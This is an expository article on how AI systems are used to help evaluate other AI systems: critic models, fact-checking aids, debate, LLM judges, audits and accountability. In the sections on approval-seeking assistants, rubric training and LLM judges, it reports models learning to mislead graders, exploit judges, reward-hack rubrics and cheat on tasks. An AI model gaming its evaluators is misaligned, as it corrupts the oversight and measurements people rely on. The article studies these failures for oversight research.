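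McAleese and colleagues also ran CriticGPT on ChatGPT training answers that one rater had called flawless. People reviewed the answers it flagged, with the critique in view, and substantially lowered the rating in 24% of cases. In a separate check without critiques, second raters gave substantially lower ratings to only 6% of "flawless" answers. CriticGPT probably did find real faults, but the two figures aren't directly comparable, because the 24% covers only answers that CriticGPT had flagged. There was also no ground truth for these answers, so some reviewers may have accepted an invented fault.

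The study doesn't test whether ratings made with CriticGPT's help train a better chatbot. McAleese and colleagues warn that a critic could remove some human biases and introduce consistent ones of its own. If every rater reads critiques from the same critic, a majority vote won't remove the critic's biases.

A four-person trial in *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority* (2026) illustrates this risk. The participants rated a conference paper using the same AI critique and gave it 5, 5, 5 and 6, while the original review ratings were 3, 6, 6 and 8. Four ratings are too few to show that the critique caused the agreement.

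### Evidence without a verdict

A program can also help by finding evidence and leaving the verdict to the grader. At Google DeepMind, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) compared this with other kinds of help in *Human-AI Complementarity*. Their fact-checking program splits a sentence into claims, searches the web, selects quotes, writes out its reasoning and gives a verdict. They ran it 50 times on each sentence and took the most common verdict. They used the share of valid runs that gave that verdict as the program's confidence.

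The test used 1,918 sentences from answers by Google's Gemini models. Careful raters had already marked each sentence as accurate or inaccurate. The program was right on 87.7% of the sentences, and individual online raters were right on 75.1%. Jain and colleagues then showed separate groups of raters, averaging 72 people each, different parts of the program's output. The table gives results for the 280 sentences on which the program's confidence was 62% or lower.

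| What raters saw | Accuracy where the program was right | Accuracy where it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No help | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results and quotes | 79.3% | 64.0% |
| Search results, quotes, reasoning and verdict | 86% | Significantly worse than with no help |
| All of these and the program's confidence | 84% | Significantly worse than with no help |

Showing raters the verdict with either the reasoning or only the program's confidence led to *over-reliance*, meaning that they did worse than unaided raters on sentences the program got wrong. Showing the verdict alone had no significant effect on those sentences. Search results and quotes were the only help that significantly improved accuracy across the 280 sentences.

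*Show me the evidence* (2026) describes two common ways to prevent over-reliance. One is to encourage people to weigh the evidence themselves, and the other is to tell them more about the system and its reliability. In Jain and colleagues' experiment, the first worked better. Telling raters that the program had low confidence didn't stop them from following its wrong verdicts, even though the confidence figures were fairly accurate.

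Jain and colleagues counted the program as wrong if its final verdict was wrong, but the quotes it had found may still have been sound. A rater could have read a good quote and reached the right answer, so correct answers in these cases don't show that people can resist misleading evidence.

The benefit also disappeared with practice. In a later round with the same pool of raters, unaided accuracy on the full set had risen from 75.1% to 82.7%. Search results and quotes no longer helped on the low-confidence sentences, and showing the reasoning, verdict and confidence made raters significantly less accurate. A company would have to keep testing whether the help it gave raters was still useful.

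### Several suggested answers

Showing people several possible answers, which might keep them from fixing on one, helped mainly when the model was right. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) gave people the two answers that GPT-5-mini rated most likely, each with a short explanation, on questions where the model had little confidence. People's accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%, about the same as the model's 37.7%. It rose by 17.4 points where the model was right but only 5.3 points where it was wrong, and the smaller gain could have been due to chance.

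Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, showed raters three answers suggested by Claude Sonnet in random order, without showing which one the model preferred. The 3,957 items included spotting unsafe plans and lies by AI systems. The majority verdict of three raters was right on 62.5% of items without help and 61.7% with it. Help raised accuracy by 7.3 points on items that Claude Sonnet got right when it answered alone, but lowered it from 36.7% to 20.6% on items the model got wrong.

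Often the right answer was on the list, but people didn't choose it. In the lie-detection task, when the model's top choice was wrong but another suggestion was right, only 11% of the people who chose from the list chose the right answer. Hiding which suggestion was the model's top choice therefore didn't stop people from making the same mistakes as the model, perhaps because the wrong answer had the most convincing explanation.

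Shi and colleagues caution that these comparisons can't show that the help caused the changes. The assistant also couldn't search the web, while the version of the model used for comparison could on two of the eight datasets, so people sometimes saw worse suggestions than the model's score implies.

### Debate before a human judge

A grader who hears from only one assistant may not think of the arguments against what it says. In *debate*, which Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed in 2018, two AI models argue for opposite answers and a judge decides between them. They assumed that it is easier to refute a lie than to tell a convincing one. Experiments usually compare debate with *consultancy*, in which researchers assign one model an answer to argue for, and that answer is wrong about half the time.

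*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reviews the early experiments, which had mixed results. Short debates didn't help people in 2022. In 2023, debate beat consultancy when the debaters could read a text that the judge couldn't see, and a 2024 study found that debate also helped weaker judges in that setup. But another 2024 study found that without a hidden text, debate wasn't consistently better than letting the judge answer alone. According to *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026), many of the judges' mistakes in the 2023 consultancies happened because the adviser obscured the relevant evidence.

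Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, tested 68 judges who already had strong opinions about COVID-19, half with mainstream views and half with sceptical ones. The judges assessed factual claims about the disease before and after talking to AI advisers, in 448 sessions with one adviser and 448 with two. The paper gives enough detail to separate the sessions in which the single adviser was right from those in which it was wrong.

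| Help | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | 63% | 70% |
| Single adviser, all sessions | 61% | 60% |
| Single adviser arguing for the right answer | 62% | 84% |
| Single adviser arguing for the wrong answer | 61% | 37% |

The single adviser was very persuasive whether it was right or wrong, so its effects on accuracy cancelled out. Debate did better overall largely because the adviser was wrong in half of its sessions. If people responded the same way to a more accurate adviser, one that was right about 70% of the time would match debate, and one that was right more often would beat it. Debate is therefore most useful when a developer has reason to think an adviser may often be wrong or dishonest.

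Carro and colleagues ran a similar comparison on little-known scientific topics, such as mirror life. People's accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after they read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5. With a single adviser, accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%. The rise after debate was statistically significant, but accuracy in that group started below the 50% expected from guessing. People who doubted their first answer and guessed would have gained almost nine points without learning which side was right. The gap between the final scores is also uncertain, because the percentages imply groups of only about 90 and 80 people.

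Combining several judges' verdicts after the debate worked better. Votes weighted by confidence were correct 45.8% of the time before the debate and 65.3% after it. Letting the judges discuss the question did not improve accuracy. In the DeepMind study, raters who saw two versions of the fact-checker's output supporting opposite verdicts were no more accurate than unaided raters, but they did not over-rely on the fact-checker.

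Results were less consistent when a language model replaced the human judge. When Carro and colleagues tested models without giving them prior beliefs, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4% but did not significantly improve most of the others. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026), language-model judges erred mostly by accepting wrong answers, which made up at least 70% of their errors in 14 of 20 set-ups.

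### Dividing the items between people and the machine

A developer can avoid over-reliance by letting the machine grade the items on which it is confident and having people grade the rest without seeing its verdicts. In the DeepMind study, people took the 280 low-confidence sentences. Their majority verdict was right on 71.3% of these, compared with 60.5% for the program. The gain over using the program for everything was

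$$\frac{280}{1918} \times (71.3 - 60.5) \approx 1.6 \text{ percentage points}$$

This raised overall accuracy from 87.7% to 89.3%, and to 91.3% when the people also saw search results and quotes. These figures are probably a little high, because Jain and colleagues chose the 62% cut-off after seeing which values worked best. Practice may explain some of the difference between 89.3% and 91.3%, since the later, more experienced raters reached 90.3% without help.

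This method needs a confidence score that is calibrated and that is lower on the program's mistakes. A program is *calibrated* if it is right on 80% of the items to which it gives 80% confidence, 60% of those to which it gives 60%, and so on. Calibration lets a developer compare the program's chance of being right with a person's. It isn't enough on its own, because a program that is right on 85% of items and reports 85% confidence on every one is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't show which items to pass to people. People also have to be better than the program on the items they receive, which won't happen if those items are hard for everyone.

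These conditions failed in Xu and colleagues' study. GPT-5-mini was right on 68.9% of the test items and the majority of human raters on 49.9%. Dividing the items between the model and the raters raised accuracy to only 69.3%, a gain too small to distinguish from chance. People were right and the model wrong on just 8.9% of items. In the tasks that involved detecting deception, the model's confidence was no better than random guessing at separating its right answers from its wrong ones.

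People could contribute more in Shi and colleagues' study, where their accuracy (62.5%) was close to Claude Sonnet's (65.3%). Someone who always knew which of the two to trust would have been right on 78.0% of items. The researchers tried 260 combinations of datasets, confidence measures and human-model pairings. Even when they used the test results to choose the best rule for each combination, accuracy averaged 0.3 points below that of the better partner alone.

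People's errors overlapped less with a model's than two models' errors did with each other, so people could still catch mistakes that a second model would miss. But if a rule sends people only the cases where the machine has low confidence, they never see the mistakes it makes confidently.

### Assistants that learn to win approval

The assistants in these studies mostly made mistakes by accident or argued for an answer that researchers had assigned. Developers may instead train an assistant on ratings of how helpful it was. This would reward convincing critiques even when they are wrong, much as RLHF made chatbots' wrong answers more convincing. An assistant could pass a test on questions with known answers before this training and mislead graders afterwards. The COVID-19 study gives a rough idea of the possible damage, since its judges' accuracy fell from 61% to 37% when a single adviser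 argued for the wrong answer.

Developers can reduce this risk by rewarding the assistant for finding errors the rater already knows about. CriticGPT's training did this with the inserted bugs, which made raters less likely to approve a critique because it sounded clever. But McAleese and colleagues note that inserted bugs differ from the ones language models naturally make. An assistant could learn to find inserted bugs and still mislead people about other errors.

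Supporters of debate propose giving the assistant an opponent with a reason to expose its errors. This protects judges only partly, because they can respond to style as well as substance. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment with 369 people in which manipulative styles of argument moved verdicts 8.6 points towards the side using them, whether or not that side was right.

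Carro and colleagues describe one study in which training models through debate improved accuracy in mathematics, but the debaters also learned to exploit the judge. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), one model proposes a solution, another criticises it and the first replies before a judge decides. This reduced reward hacking compared with ordinary training on AI feedback. The judge was a language model, though, so the result doesn't show that human judges would be as hard to exploit.

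An honest debater may also fail to find the error, because its opponent can split a false claim into so many plausible steps that the honest debater knows one must be wrong but can't say which. This is the *obfuscated argument problem*. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) describes a newer form of debate, prover–estimator debate, that makes progress on this problem, but its guarantees hold only on average and under weaker assumptions about what the debaters' best strategies achieve.

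Evidence-only help also limits the assistant's influence by letting a rater open the source and read the quote in context. But an assistant that had learned to seek approval could still leave out a quote that contradicts its answer.

*Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* proposes accepting a claim only if it passes a series of checks, each with a known limit on how often a false claim passes. If a false claim had at most a 20% chance of passing each check, whatever had happened in the earlier ones, it would have at most a 0.2³ = 0.8% chance of passing all three in a series of three. The condition matters because a model's answers can influence which questions the person asks next. If the model could steer her towards checks that its false claim would pass, more checks would make her more confident without making the verdict more reliable.

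## When is it reasonable to rely on an evaluator that people cannot fully check?

Suppose a hospital uses a program to grade a chatbot's answers about medicines. A pharmacist can check an answer about a standard dose in a few minutes with a reference book. Nobody can easily check an answer about the best treatment plan for a patient with five illnesses, because experts disagree and the results may take years to appear. The program has graded 95% of the dose answers correctly, compared with 88% for pharmacists. The hospital has to decide whether to trust the program's grades for treatment plans too.

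### The argument from a good record

An evaluator with a better record on cases people can check will probably also do better on similar cases they can't check, which is the argument for relying on it. This assumes that the record is accurate, that the two kinds of case are similar, and that using the evaluator doesn't change what it has to grade.

The hospital can check the record's accuracy by comparing the grades with a reliable ground truth. It is harder to show that the unchecked cases are similar to the checked ones, since people often leave cases unchecked because they are more difficult. A program that has memorised the reference book would do well on dose questions but might still be poor at weighing the risks of five illnesses.

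The hospital could sort the dose questions by how long a pharmacist needs to settle them. If the program leads by about 7 points on both the two-minute questions and the two-hour ones, its lead may well continue on harder cases. If the lead disappears on the two-hour questions, the hospital has little reason to expect a lead on treatment plans. The hospital could also pay specialists to spend a week checking each of 30 treatment plans. Many cases that seem uncheckable are only too expensive to check in bulk, and a small sample of them is better evidence than a long record on a different kind of case.

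The pharmacists' 88%, like the program's 95%, comes from dose questions, so it is no better a guide to accuracy on treatment plans. The pharmacists may have relevant training, but the hospital would need evidence that this training makes their grades more accurate than the program's.

### What an audit can show

An audit of randomly chosen items can put a limit on an evaluator's error rate. Suppose the hospital checks 300 random grades on dose questions and finds no errors. If the program's true error rate were *p*, the chance of a clean audit would be

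$$(1-p)^{300}$$

If the error rate were 1%, the chance of finding no errors in 300 items would be 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 4.9%, and at higher error rates it would be lower. The hospital can therefore say with 95% confidence that the error rate is below about 1%. When an audit of *n* items finds no errors, the upper limit on the error rate at this confidence level is roughly 3/*n*.

| Random items checked | Errors found | Error rate below, with 95% confidence |
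|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0 | 9.5% |
| 300 | 0 | 1.0% |
| 300 | 3 | 2.6% |
| 3,000 | 0 | 0.1% |

An error rate just under 1% would still mean almost 10,000 wrong grades in a million. The program could also grade one group of cases badly even if its overall error rate is low. If only three of the 300 questions were about children, finding no errors in those three would show only that the error rate for children is below 63%. To show that it is below 1%, the hospital would have to check 300 questions about children and find no errors.

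The auditors also have to recognise errors. If they miss 41% of them, as the developers who screened SWE-bench's tests may have done, an audit of 300 items that finds no errors puts the upper limit on the error rate at about 1.7%. Checking more items won't help them find a kind of error they can't recognise.

The limit applies only to items drawn the same way as the audited ones. It doesn't cover treatment plans, and it stops covering dose questions if the chatbot starts writing different answers to them.

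### Why training breaks the guarantee

Training is meant to change the answers. The effect is easiest to see in *best-of-n sampling*, in which a chatbot writes *n* answers to a question and the developer keeps the highest-scoring one.

If one chatbot answer in 200 is dangerous but scores higher than any safe answer, an audit of 300 random answers has a 22% chance of including no dangerous ones. Even an audit that caught one or two would suggest a low error rate. But the more answers the chatbot writes for the evaluator to choose from, the more likely the evaluator is to choose a dangerous one.

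| Answers written per question | Chance that the chosen answer is dangerous |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5% |
| 16 | 7.7% |
| 100 | 39% |
| 1,000 | 99% |

Every row uses the same program and chatbot, and only the amount of selection differs. Reinforcement learning can do more damage because it also makes the chatbot write such answers more often.

McKinney and colleagues cite Anthropic's 2022 work on RLHF, in which the reward model became worse at predicting people's preferences as the answers' scores rose, so it was least reliable on the answers that training favours. A developer who wants a valid limit on the error rate has to audit the answers the system produces after training, and audit again if training continues.

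### The overoptimisation curve

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured how far a developer can optimise against a reward model before the damage outweighs the benefit. Human ratings would have cost too much, so they used a large reward model in place of people and called its scores "gold". They trained smaller reward models to predict which of two answers the large model scored higher, then optimised a chatbot's answers against the smaller models.

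The smaller model's score kept climbing. The gold score rose at first, levelled off and then fell, which the researchers call *overoptimisation*. For best-of-n sampling, the gain in the gold score followed the formula

$$R = d(\alpha - \beta d)$$

Here *d* is the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far the optimised answers have moved from the starting model's. The number α sets how quickly the score rises at first, and β sets how quickly the losses grow. The gain peaks at *d* = α/2β and returns to zero at twice that distance. Gao and colleagues fitted the formula to data with up to 1,000 answers per question, and it correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000. Reinforcement learning followed a slightly different formula with the same rise and fall.

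Random error in the smaller model can't explain the fall. Suppose its score is the true quality plus unrelated noise, and both follow bell curves. The share of any measured gain that is real is then

$$\frac{\text{variance of quality}}{\text{variance of quality} + \text{variance of noise}}$$

If the two variances are equal, true quality still rises, but at half the apparent rate. It falls only if something else goes wrong. Gao and colleagues mainly blame answers unlike those in the reward model's training data. For example, longer answers may have been better in that data, but stop being better past some length.

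Larger reward models and more comparisons both improved the gold score. The usual penalty for drifting from the starting model helped only by stopping the drift earlier, though the researchers caution that this may depend on their settings. The experiment also leaves out human raters' mistakes, because the gold model's score was correct by definition. The chatbots of 2022 were too weak to manipulate an evaluator deliberately, and Gao and colleagues warned that their curves might not hold for systems that can.

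A newer study asks how much more optimisation a developer can afford with more data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, prove that in a simplified model the largest achievable gain grows roughly in proportion to

$$\sqrt{\min(\log M, K)}$$

where *M* is the number of comparisons and *K* is the divergence the developer allows. Once *K* exceeds log *M*, further optimisation can't add to the gain and risks overoptimisation. More data raises the limit very slowly. Going from 1,000 comparisons to a million doubles log *M*, which raises the limit by only about 41%.

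In experiments with 600 to 300,000 comparisons, the predicted dependence on *M* accounted for 95–99% of the variation in the best gain, although a plain logarithm fitted almost as well in several of them. A large reward model again stood in for people, so nobody yet knows whether the formula holds for human ratings.

### Training against rubrics and LLM judges

The same rise and fall appears when an LLM judge grades answers with a rubric. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model on medical questions, using the inexpensive GPT-4o-mini as the judge. Every 20 steps, a stronger model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, also graded the trained model's answers to a separate set of questions. The score from Sonnet peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and averaged 28.2% over steps 400 to 600, while the score from GPT-4o-mini on the same questions kept rising, to 72%. On science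 questions, the stronger judge's score fell by over 21 points from its peak.

If the stronger judge were consistently too strict, its scores would be lower throughout, but they wouldn't start falling while the other judge's scores rose. The stronger judge's errors could still have changed as the answers changed, so its falling scores don't prove that the answers got worse.

*Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a judge's score as true quality plus bias plus noise. In this model, reward hacking means that training raises the bias while true quality stays flat or falls.

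Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, tracked how a judge's mistakes build up during training. At regular intervals, they had three stronger models check whether answers met the rubric criteria that the judge had just begun to credit. With GPT-4o-mini judging answers to medical questions, the share of these criteria that all three models rejected rose from 39% to 65%. With GPT-OSS-120B, a better judge, it stayed between 15% and 21%. The three models can also be wrong, but the comparison suggests that a better judge makes this kind of reward hacking much less common without eliminating it.

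A judge that applies the rubric correctly can still train a worse chatbot. In the medical run with the better judge, the three stronger models preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8% of prompts when grading with the rubric, but preferred the original model's answers on 78.4% when judging overall quality without it. Training had made the answers more complete but less accurate, less relevant and much wordier. About 90% of the rubrics' weight rewarded including something, such as a fact or a disclaimer, and very little rewarded avoiding errors.

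Yang and colleagues tried to reduce the reward for shortcuts by ignoring a random 30% or 50% of the criteria at each training step. On science questions, the stronger judge's score still fell by 18.0 points with 30% ignored and 16.4 with 50% ignored, compared with 21.5 when all the criteria were used.

A developer could also stop training when the stronger judge's score peaks. This works as long as she mostly keeps that judge out of the training. If she runs 100 versions of the training and keeps the one the stronger judge scores highest, she is also selecting for that judge's errors.

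People can also exploit LLM judges directly. *LLMs Cannot Reliably Judge (Yet?)* (2025) found that current judges remain vulnerable to text designed to manipulate them, and that the wording of a judge's instructions makes a large difference. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) points out that someone can generate many candidates until one fools the judge, as in the best-of-n example. Cheating by models also makes their abilities harder to measure. METR (2026), an organisation that tests AI models, estimated that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol could complete half of software tasks that take a person about 11 hours if cheating attempts counted as failures. If they counted as successes, the estimate rose to over 270 hours. METR considered neither figure robust.

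### Judges that make the same mistakes

Asking several LLM judges instead of one is a weaker safeguard than it seems. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) had nine models from seven developers decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. A hundred people had already labelled each of the 1,000 items, and Kohli treated their majority verdict as correct.

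The average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.391, where 0 means unrelated errors and 1 means identical ones. A standard formula from survey statistics converts this into an equivalent number of independent votes:

$$\frac{9}{1 + 8 \times 0.391} \approx 2.2$$

With the same correlation, even an unlimited number of judges would be worth only 1/0.391 ≈ 2.6 votes.

The nine judges' majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, barely more than the best single judge (71.8%). If their errors had been independent, it should have been right about 94% of the time. All nine agreed on 319 items and were wrong on 9.1% of those, compared with about 0.02% if their errors had been independent. Items that were difficult for every judge explained only a small part of the shortfall.

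Judges from different companies still made similar errors. The two with the most similar errors were Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Having the judges reason step by step made their errors slightly more alike.

A panel can still be useful. The worst judge was right only 64.4% of the time, so a developer who doesn't know which judge is best would be safer with the panel. The panel can also help her decide what people should check. The majority was right on only 63.1% of the items that split the judges, so she could send those items to people, as long as they also check some unanimous verdicts.

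Kohli estimates that ten human labels are equivalent to about four to six independent votes, so adding a person may help more than adding another model. But the estimate comes from classification tasks, and some of the sentences were ambiguous enough that the majority's answer may not be the only reasonable one. The judges' errors might overlap more or less when they grade long answers.

### Who answers for a verdict?

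Even if a program is very accurate, somebody has to answer for its wrong verdicts, as with the student's essay. If a program wrongly rejects 1% of 10,000 loan applicants, 100 people need someone who can explain the decision, reverse it and compensate them.

Hill (2026), in *Judgement in the Age of Jev*, distinguishes evaluation from authorisation. Evaluating a loan application means judging it against some criterion, while authorising a decision means accepting that the evaluation is a good enough reason to act. A bank can let a program evaluate applications and still hold a person or committee accountable for how the bank uses the results. So the argument from accountability doesn't require a person to grade every application.

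Many organisations instead have a person approve each verdict, but that approval may mean very little. Someone who signs off 400 verdicts in an eight-hour day has 72 seconds for each. If she approves nearly all of them, the records will show that she made the decisions, although in practice the program did. The bank could test whether she is really checking by including some verdicts it knows are wrong and counting how many she stops. If she stops almost none, applicants can blame her for a wrong verdict, but her approval does not protect them from one.

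She may also lack the information she needs. Hill warns that important qualifications can disappear before a case reaches the person who authorises it. For example, "Probably safe if the patient's kidneys are healthy" might reach her as a score of 0.82.

Whoever set the program's threshold may be the one really deciding. If a manager lowers the passing score from 0.8 to 0.7, she may change hundreds of verdicts without reading any of the applications. It would make more sense to hold her responsible for those verdicts than to hold the employee responsible, who had 72 seconds to approve each one. The bank would still need someone with the time and authority to hear appeals.

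Hill also suggests that cheaper machine evaluation could lead organisations to use far more of it, for example by checking every transaction instead of one in ten. The paper doesn't test this hypothesis, which was prompted by a company's claims for its product. If it is right, individual sign-off will become even harder to do properly.

### Four policies for using an evaluator

An organisation with an evaluator it can't fully check has several options, and each assumes something different.

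| Policy | What it assumes |
|---|---|
| Let the program decide everything | It is better than people on the cases that matter, and will stay better |
| Let people veto its verdicts | People can tell which verdicts are wrong |
| Let it decide, and audit a random sample | Auditors can recognise errors, and nobody can predict which items they will check |
| Let it decide only where outcomes later become known | Outcomes arrive soon enough, and for a fair range of cases |

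**Full deference** takes the least effort and keeps people from overriding the program when it is right. It suits low-stakes work that changes little, such as marking practice quizzes. However, nobody would notice if the program got worse.

A human veto lets people correct mistakes that the program has no way to detect, such as a missing page. But the bail judges and hiring managers who could overrule a program mostly made the results worse. An organisation can reduce this risk by allowing vetoes only from people who have information the program lacks, and by having them record it so that others can check whether such vetoes help.

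A random audit corrects few errors itself. If a program gets 100 of 1,000 verdicts wrong, checking 50 random verdicts will find about five errors. The main benefit is early warning. Suppose a hospital checks 50 verdicts a week and investigates if it finds three or more errors. With an error rate of 1%, it would investigate needlessly in about 1.4% of weeks. If the rate rose to 5%, it would have a 46% chance of noticing in any one week and a 71% chance within two. The audit therefore protects well against a general decline, but a sample of 50 would probably miss a rare disaster. For a system in training, the sample also has to come from its latest outputs.

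The evidence for deferring to a program is strongest where outcomes become known, because those outcomes keep testing the program without anyone having to grade its verdicts. Some outcomes may still be missing, such as how long rejected job applicants would have stayed. A firm could find out by hiring a few low-scoring applicants at random, if it were willing to accept the cost.

This policy also leaves out much of the work people want evaluators for, including most essays and chatbot answers. The hospital could not use the program on treatment plans until it knew how the patients had fared. Until then, it would rely on pharmacists whose record on those plans is just as unknown.
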